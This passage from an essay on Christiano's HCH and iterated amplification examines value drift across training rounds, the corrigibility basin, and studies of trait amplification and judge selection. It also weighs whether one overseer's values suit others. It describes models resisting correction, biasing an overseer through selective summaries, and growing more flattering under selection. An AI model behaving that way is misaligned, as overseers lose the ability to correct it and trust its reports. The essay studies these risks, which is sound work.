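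Armstrong thought that both problems would be easy to patch, but that it would be disastrous to keep patching until nobody could find another hole. Someone familiar with Ought's work replied that dividing work into small tasks lets people inspect them and find where things went wrong, but conceded that this gets messy after distillation, which hides the small tasks inside a network.

### Losses that compound and errors that get corrected

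Let $f_n$ be the share of what H cares about that still guides the model after $n$ rounds. If each round keeps 99% of it, 20 rounds leave

$$0.99^{20} \approx 0.82,$$

and 100 rounds leave about 37%. No single round looks alarming, and a test that compared each model only with the one before it would report 99% every time.

Christiano and colleagues observed a loss of this kind in their puzzles. X was always less accurate than the team it imitated. The team did slightly worse on questions at one level of difficulty than X did at the level below, because it needed several correct answers from X at once. In these puzzles, more training could largely make up the difference, because H always divided questions correctly and this pulled X towards the correct answer.

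Christiano hopes that something similar would happen with values. His argument is that a corrigible model knows it understands its overseer only approximately, and also knows that the overseer would want the approximation to improve. It would therefore help to make its successor more faithful than itself. Suppose each round recovers a share $c$ of whatever is missing:

$$f_{n+1} = 0.99 f_n + c\,(1 - 0.99 f_n).$$

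If $c$ is 10%, $f$ settles at about 92% and stays there in all later rounds. If $c$ is 50%, it settles at 99%. Even weak correction stops the decline, which is why Christiano calls the basin of attraction broad, and developers would only need to start somewhere inside it.

The calculation assumes that the correction pulls towards H's values. But a model can only correct towards its own representation of those values, and if part of them is missing from both the model's values and that representation, $c$ is zero for that part. Suppose H cares about tenants' children as much as owners' children, but an early model learned to count complaints, which tenants rarely make. Correction in a later model could then make it better at counting complaints without restoring H's equal concern for tenants' children.

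Christiano's plan addresses this by having H take part in every round. He doesn't drift with the models and could notice the tenants, but he depends on the models to tell him what is going on. Armstrong compares this to a king whose ministers summarise the world for him. By choosing what to include, they can push him towards almost any decision without saying anything false, and they needn't conspire if they all have the same bias. So H corrects errors well when he can see them himself, as in the early rounds.

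A commenter on Armstrong's post regretted that Ajeya Cotra's article explaining the scheme didn't mention corrigibility, which is central to Christiano's plan. As the commenter understood the plan, corrigibility may be easier to learn than someone's values, and small errors in it may do less harm. A model with slightly wrong values has a reason to resist correction, whereas it would presumably take a larger error to make a corrigible model resist. The commenter added that this advantage might not be real, and that the scheme works only if H is himself trying to be corrigible, which rules out an H who manipulates his successors.

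In *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, Jeremy Gillen objects to the picture of a basin. He describes it as an abstract way of talking about engineers who test a design, find its faults and fix them. On that reading, much of the correcting depends on how good the engineers are at finding problems, and corrigibility mainly keeps the system from getting in their way. Then $c$ would depend on people as well as on the model, and would probably shrink as models got harder to understand.

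*A broad basin of attraction around human values?* raises the further problem that a corrigible AI stays under the control of an overseer whose own values may already be distorted, for instance by messages that some AI optimised to persuade them. The AI and the overseer would end up with the right values only if there were also a basin of attraction around the overseer's actual values, so that slightly distorted values tended to return to them. But then a model that learned those values directly and slightly wrongly could presumably drift back to them too, and corrigibility would lose much of its special appeal.

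### How closely a model can imitate one person

The 99% figure is only an illustration. Studies of "digital twins", language models instructed to answer as a particular person would, give some idea of how close current methods come. These studies cover only the first step, in which a model imitates H working alone.

Olivier Toubia and colleagues published a large data set for this purpose in 2025. About 2,000 Americans answered some 500 questions on their personality, attitudes and economic choices, and later answered some of them again. The researchers gave a language model each person's other answers and had it predict the answers to the repeated questions. The resulting twins were right about 72% of the time. The people themselves repeated their earlier answers only about 82% of the time, so a twin that matched a person on 99% of answers would be more consistent than the person.

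These figures overstate how good the twins are. If 75% of people agree with a statement, a model that predicts "agree" for everyone is right 75% of the time without using any information about individuals. A better test is whether people who agree more strongly than average have twins that do too. Tianyi Peng, Toubia and colleagues carried out 19 such studies, also in 2025, and found a correlation of only about 0.2 between people's answers and their twins'. The twins were about 75% accurate, no better than models given only each person's demographic details. Personal information did improve the correlation, and the twins did better on questions about personality and social life than on political ones.

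Political questions are probably closer than most of the others to what an organisation would want from H's values. But the results for these twins may understate how well a model could imitate H, because H would supply thousands of worked decisions instead of a questionnaire, and developers could train a model on them instead of just including them in a prompt. The results also overstate how well the twins copy a person's values, because they compare stated attitudes. A twin that matched every answer Martin gave about honesty would describe him as honest, whether or not he acted honestly.

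### Training models on their predecessors' answers

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to a trait over many rounds of training. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further.) They gave a model one of seven traits by training it on a small set of examples. The traits included flattery, general misalignment, contempt for humanity, superstitious optimism (which they called "lucky") and gushing mysticism ("bliss"). They then had the model produce new text, trained a fresh copy of the original model on it, and repeated the cycle, so that only the text passed from one generation to the next.

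Another model scored how strongly each generation showed the trait, from 1 to 100. If $s$ is the score, the researchers counted a run as amplification when

$$s(M_j) - s(M_{\text{seed}}) \ge 15$$

for some generation $j$ from the fourth onwards. This was rare. When models wrote free-form documents, it happened in 12 of 270 trials. It was also fragile. With 24 starting examples and 30 or 40 new ones per cycle, the lucky trait grew, but with 26 starting examples it had almost disappeared by the sixth cycle. Models whose traits grew usually became less coherent, and one lucky model ended up writing almost nothing but emojis.

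Roe and colleagues find this reassuring, since a model's bad habits mostly fade or stay as they were. But if the seeded trait were H's honesty, its decay towards the original model's level would be the compounding loss that an organisation fears. More encouragingly, bliss stayed roughly constant with 250 or 1,000 new examples per cycle, and with enough starting examples it lasted for at least 20 cycles. At a loss of 1% per cycle, a score of 80 would have fallen to about 65 by then. So a trait can survive repeated imitation if each generation passes on enough text, although a tone of voice that affects every sentence is surely easier to pass on than a scruple that matters once in 10,000 answers.

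The exceptions came from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to make one response more likely and another less likely. Roe and colleagues used it to make the latest model's responses more likely and the original model's less likely. Bliss and lucky kept increasing when each round continued from the previous model, in some runs until they reached an extreme. The growth mostly vanished when each round started again from the original model, and in the one exception it stopped after the second cycle.

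This form of DPO rewards a model for moving further from its starting point, so some growth is unsurprising. The growth matters for HCH because Christiano's plan includes learning from approval as well as imitation. Starting afresh each round seems an easy precaution, but it would keep developers from building on earlier improvements.

This setup is quite different from amplification. The traits were exaggerated, the models had at most 32 billion parameters, and Roe and colleagues measured each trait with only 12 prompts. No person or team improved the answers between rounds, and the tasks never got harder. The study therefore tests $A[n+1]$ only on $T[n]$ and doesn't answer Armstrong's question about $T[n+1]$.

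### Letting a judge choose what the next model learns

Armstrong's first story, in which H keeps the plans he likes, depends on selection. *Value Dynamics*, a five-week project from a BlueDot course, measured how selection changes a model. The experimenter trained two small models (4 and 7 billion parameters) to prefer risky gambles or to write insecure code. In each round, a model wrote six answers to every prompt, a judge kept the two it preferred, and the model trained on those. The experimenter then used new prompts to measure the value on a scale from 0 to 1. For insecure code, these prompts were questions about the model's own coding habits.

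Two quantities predicted most of what happened. Spread, $\sigma$, is how much the six answers differ in the value, measured as a standard deviation. Agreement, $\rho$, is the correlation between the judge's preferences and the value. The rule comes from animal breeding, where the next generation resembles the animals that the breeder kept:

$$\text{average of kept answers} - \text{average of all six} \approx \sigma\rho.$$

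The model's next score was then close to the average score of the answers it had trained on. Using that average to predict the next score gave a mean error of 0.081 over 340 rounds, compared with 0.128 for predicting no change. Forecasts of a run's final value from first-round measurements alone were off by 0.118, compared with 0.431 for predicting no change.

Now suppose that H judges a model's reports, which vary in how flattering they are. On a scale of flattery, the average is 0.2, the spread is 0.2 and the agreement is 0.3, perhaps because the flattering reports are also better written. Each round adds 0.06, so if the spread and agreement stay the same, five rounds take flattery from 0.2 to 0.5. This can happen without H wanting flattery or even noticing it. A careful account of his values would therefore not be enough to predict what the model learns from his choices, because it also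 learns any traits that accompany the answers he prefers.

By the same rule, self-correction is possible only if the answers differ. If all six are equally flattering, the spread is zero, and even a judge that strongly disfavors flattery can't select against it. In one run of the experiment, a value had become stuck for this reason, and it moved again after the experimenter mixed in answers from the original model. In another, the value had climbed almost to the top of the scale before a judge that always preferred the safer gamble reversed the climb. These were single runs, but they suggest that the old models each round of training is meant to replace may still be useful, because H may need to compare their answers with the new model's to see what has changed.

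The forecasts were wrong mostly because agreement shifted during a run. As the model changed, the answers given to the judge also changed, and the judge's preferences came to correlate with different things. Some runs differed only in their random seed, yet the value ended higher in one and lower in another.

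## Whether the original's values match anyone else's

Even if the copying, the tree and the training all work perfectly, the town council gets answers that serve exactly what H cares about, and its members don't care about exactly the same things as H, as Udell's critic pointed out. People live with such differences all the time without much trouble. Whether the differences would cause as little trouble with H in the tree depends on how much of people's everyday agreement comes from their circumstances.

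### Why neighbours mostly agree

H and his neighbour Joan could disagree about what makes a life go well and still both want a doctor in the village. Fin Moorhouse and Will MacAskill discuss this kind of agreement in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on whether people will agree about what makes the future good. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied preferences matter both want good health, though neither values it for its own sake. They agree while health is scarce. Once they have all they can use, they turn to what they value in itself, and the person who values pleasure might design a life of undifferentiated bliss that the other would find nearly empty.

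People also have practical reasons to conform, since those with strange moral views lose friends and trading partners. This pressure can change what they believe as well as what they say. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US government, after its president reported a revelation. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy.

In a LessWrong thread headed *I still endorse my Reducing Goodhart sequence*, commenters on an essay by Carlsmith disagreed about how much of ordinary cooperation is self-interest. One thought that completely selfish people would stop giving to charity but would still trade and obey the law, because being trusted benefits them. Another replied that the economy depends on people behaving decently when nobody is looking, and that the roughly 1% of people who fail to do so already cause enough damage.

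If the first commenter is right about H, his fairness to his neighbours is an instrumental goal, like Martin's honesty, and it could disappear once he no longer needs them. With the tree, he needs less help with thinking, but he still can't replace a pipe unless the council acts on his answer. But if the council gets into the habit of doing whatever he recommends, he directs its money without having to persuade anyone.

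### A 60:40 disagreement

Suppose H and Joan both care about health and wildlife. H weights them 60:40 and Joan 40:60. The council is considering three plans for an old factory site.

| Plan | Gain for health | Gain for wildlife | Value to H | Value to Joan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean up the whole site | 10 | 8 | 9.2 | 8.8 |
| Clean up half of it | 6 | 5 | 5.6 | 5.4 |
| Fence it off | 2 | 3 | 2.4 | 2.6 |

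They rank the plans identically, and could sit on the council together for years without discovering that they differ. Now let one of them divide a budget $R$, with $x$ going to health and $y$ to wildlife. If their values are linear,

$$U_H = 0.6x + 0.4y, \qquad U_J = 0.4x + 0.6y.$$

H spends everything on health and Joan spends everything on wildlife, and they would do the same even if their weights were 51:49 and 49:51. When Joan decides, H gets $0.4R$ instead of $0.6R$. His loss grows with the budget $R$, from 2 when the budget is 10, which is hardly worth arguing over, to 2,000 when it is 10,000.

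With diminishing returns, such as $U_H = 0.6\ln x + 0.4\ln y$, H splits any budget 60:40 and Joan splits it 40:60. Letting Joan decide is then about as bad for H as losing 8% of the budget, compared with a third in the linear case. So how much H loses when Joan decides depends heavily on whether their values have diminishing returns.

Even in the linear case, H gets two-thirds of what he could have had, because he likes wildlife too. Joan's choice would be worthless to him only if she spent the money on something he doesn't care about at all.

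### Carlsmith's argument about other people

Carlsmith considers how common that might be in *An even deeper atheism* (2024). He starts from an argument, associated with Yudkowsky, that a very powerful AI with slightly wrong values would create a world with almost nothing of value. For example, an AI that understood everything about human happiness except boredom might give people one ideal experience repeated forever. The argument is that two sets of values can agree about the options people normally face but disagree about the far larger range that a powerful optimiser searches. The best option according to one set might then be no better than a random option according to the other.

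How much Joan loses depends on how closely her ratings match H's among the most extreme plans. Suppose that both sets of ratings are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that their correlation is 0.9. If H picks his favourite of 1,000 plans, it scores about 3.2 by his standards and 2.9 by Joan's. If he picks from a million, it scores about 4.9 and 4.4. Joan falls further behind what she could have chosen for herself, but she still benefits from the longer search. The argument works only if the correlation disappears among extreme plans, in which case she should expect a score near 0. Carlsmith acknowledges that the argument needs a much fuller account of when and why this happens.

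Carlsmith asks why the argument wouldn't also apply to other people, since nothing in it is specific to machines. Some of his friends would be happy with a world of repeated bliss, or one where everyone lives in a simulation. Classical utilitarians, who want the most happiness after subtracting suffering, get on well with negative utilitarians, who only want less suffering. But given unlimited power, the first group would fill the universe with bliss, and the second might prefer it empty. Many people also want good things mainly for themselves and their families, so their aims conflict even without unusual philosophical views.

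Carlsmith finds several of the argument's premises questionable, and he doesn't accept its implication that a person can trust nobody else with great power. Someone who accepted every step couldn't even trust themselves next week, since a book or a bout of indigestion might have changed them slightly. Carlsmith thinks a great many people would use such power far better than an AI that only wanted paperclips. If the argument seems to exaggerate the danger from other people, he says, that may be a clue to how much it exaggerates the danger from some AIs.

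A commenter objected that the argument would make ordinary population growth a disaster, because every new person has different values and dilutes everyone else's influence. He would rather live among 8 billion people than 800 million. The reply was that Carlsmith was imagining a single person who rearranges the whole universe, whereas ordinary people share many concerns and mostly care about each other for their own sake. Adding billions of people who cooperated only when it benefited them would be very bad. H in the tree is somewhere between an ordinary neighbour and a ruler of the universe. He has far more thinking behind him than any neighbour, but no power to act.

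### Whether more thought would bring people together

H and Joan might eventually agree if they both thought for long enough. Carlsmith calls this a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". Moorhouse and MacAskill compare reflection to walking. Two people who set off from the same spot in slightly different directions are still close together after ten metres, but far apart after 100 miles. Even if H and Joan both became classical utilitarians, they would still have to agree on which experiences are best and what kinds of brain produce them most efficiently. If there is an objective moral truth, more people would presumably come to believe it, but Forethought's essay suggests that most would find it too strange to want to act on it.

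One LessWrong commenter was more hopeful. He suspected that people's moral theories mostly rationalise what they already do, and that their instincts are more alike than their theories. For example, people disagree in surveys about whether to endanger one life to save ten, but he thought they would act much more alike if they regularly had to make such decisions. Nobody has observed people reflecting for nearly as long as the tree would, so both sides are guessing.

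Another difficulty with HCH is that only H gets the extra thinking. H might have reached any of several views, and even if Joan would eventually have reached the same one he did, she hasn't yet. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE. If the tree's advice depended on a moral conclusion that took 50,000 hours to reach, the council would be in roughly the priest's position.

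### Caring about what others want

H's values could also include Joan getting what she wants, in which case he could pursue his goals as hard as he likes without neglecting hers. Another commenter thought this was the main reason for optimism, provided that "you pick the right human".

Such concern has to be surprisingly strong to make a difference in the linear case. If H adds a share $w$ of Joan's utility to his own, he maximises

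$$U_H + wU_J = (0.6+0.4w)\,x + (0.4+0.6w)\,y.$$

Health has the larger weight whenever $w$ is below 1, so H still spends everything on health unless he cares about Joan's wishes at least as much as his own. With diminishing returns, a moderate concern for her does change his spending. If $w$ is 0.5, he moves from a 60:40 split to about 53:47.

A limit on what H may decide works differently. If he thinks half the money is Joan's to spend, he leaves it alone even if he considers her choices foolish. Carlsmith defends this kind of restraint in his next essay. He imagines a sect of kind, law-abiding people whose great pleasure is filling their garages with paperclips, and says a liberal society has no more reason to object to them than to stamp collectors. People in a liberal society are expected to respect certain boundaries and deal with each other cooperatively, which they can do without wanting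 the same things. If the sect honestly earned control of nearly all the universe's resources, Carlsmith would consider the result a catastrophic waste, but he thinks it would be very different from killing people and taking their property.

An H who respects boundaries would leave many decisions to the people they affect, such as what Joan keeps in her own garage. This helps less when people have to share the outcome, as they do with a town's only water system.

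### When compromise is cheap

People with plenty of resources can often give each other most of what they want. In one of Moorhouse and MacAskill's examples, most people would be satisfied with a pleasant civilisation in the Milky Way, while a small group wants to create as much wellbeing as possible. The majority could keep the Milky Way and leave other galaxies to the small group, and each side would get nearly the best future it could imagine.

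This works because the majority's wants are easy to satisfy. It doesn't work for H and Joan if their values are linear, because their utilities always add up to the budget:

$$U_H + U_J = x + y = R.$$

Whatever one of them gains, the other loses, so no deal can make both better off than dividing the money would. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect this to be a common problem between people with similar views. For example, two people who care most about worship but disagree about which god to worship may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

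Abundance doesn't necessarily make people generous. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that the world's billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn about $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and that they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. Unscrupulous people could also exploit bargaining. For example, someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat them to get concessions from someone who does.

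The outcome of any deal depends on what each side can do without the other. The council can ignore H's answer and ask someone else, which gives H a good reason to take the council's wishes into account. The council would lose that advantage if it gave the tree direct control of its budget or could no longer manage without the tree.

### Questions that leave the choice to others

Udell wanted HCH as a research assistant, and much research doesn't require H and Joan to agree on what is good. For example, both would give the same price for new pipes. They would disagree about which project the council should fund, but the council could ask how much each project would do for health and wildlife, then make the choice itself. The tree's values would then matter much less, as long as H reports the figures honestly and includes options he dislikes.

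Some judgements would remain, such as which harms to count and how much evidence to require. In *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?* (2022), the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller doubts that a system can serve even one household without taking sides, if it includes two parents, an impulsive teenager, a toddler and a grandparent with Alzheimer's. A commenter replied that some improvements would please almost everyone, such as saving people who are dying of cancer. Miller wasn't persuaded, because people don't agree on putting serious public money into research on longer lives, and many believe that death is natural and good. Still, almost everyone would support a lot of useful work. For example, hardly anyone wants children to drink lead, even if people disagree about which streets should have their pipes replaced first.

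Udell's most ambitious hope, that HCH would finish solving the alignment problem, is harder to keep within such limits. A contributor to the forum thread *better futures discussion thread with fin moorhouse* describes two groups who both want to prevent obvious catastrophes from advanced AI. One wants the future to stay recognisably human, while the other hopes for successors very different from us. An H from either group could give much the same help with preventing a catastrophe. But if the council's successors asked him to design the next AI system, which group he belonged to could matter more than anything else about him.

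### A group with rules

When the critic suggested treating H as a group, Udell agreed that a group with bylaws might resist dangerous ideas better. Members of a group also have to persuade one another, which restores some of the conditions that keep neighbours reasonable. One LessWrong commenter wouldn't trust even himself with great power, and said he only knew how to reflect among rough equals.

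But a group may have no single set of values for the tree to preserve. Suppose three researchers have to advise the council on replacing its pipes. They all agree that the council should replace them only if the harm from lead outweighs the disruption and it is fair to charge every household.

| | Does the harm outweigh the disruption? | Is it fair to charge every household? | Should the council go ahead? |
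|---|---|---|---|
| First researcher | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second researcher | Yes | No | No |
| Third researcher | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the group votes on the whole question, it advises against replacement. If it sends the first two questions to copies of itself, both answers are yes, and a group that relies on them will recommend replacement. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. It is a particular problem for HCH, which works by splitting questions up. A single H with consistent views would give the same advice either way, but the group's advice depends on how it divides the question, even though nobody's values have changed.

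A group's decision rule can affect its choices as much as its members' values do. Suppose two members share H's weights, one shares Joan's, and all three have linear values. Under majority vote the whole budget goes to health, but if each member controls a third of the budget, a third goes to wildlife. A perfect copy of the group would keep its rule, so part of what the tree inherits would come from the people who wrote that rule.

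Adding more members would make the group more representative, and in principle it could include everyone. Carlsmith describes Yudkowsky's argument that programmers who could have an AI carry out their own idealised wishes should include all of humanity, partly out of fairness. But eight billion people can't spend an hour together answering a question about pipes, so an organisation that built HCH would have to choose a few of them and decide how they should settle disagreements. Joan might accept that arrangement without sharing the members' values, much as people accept a verdict from a jury they didn't choose, but she would want to know who chose the members.
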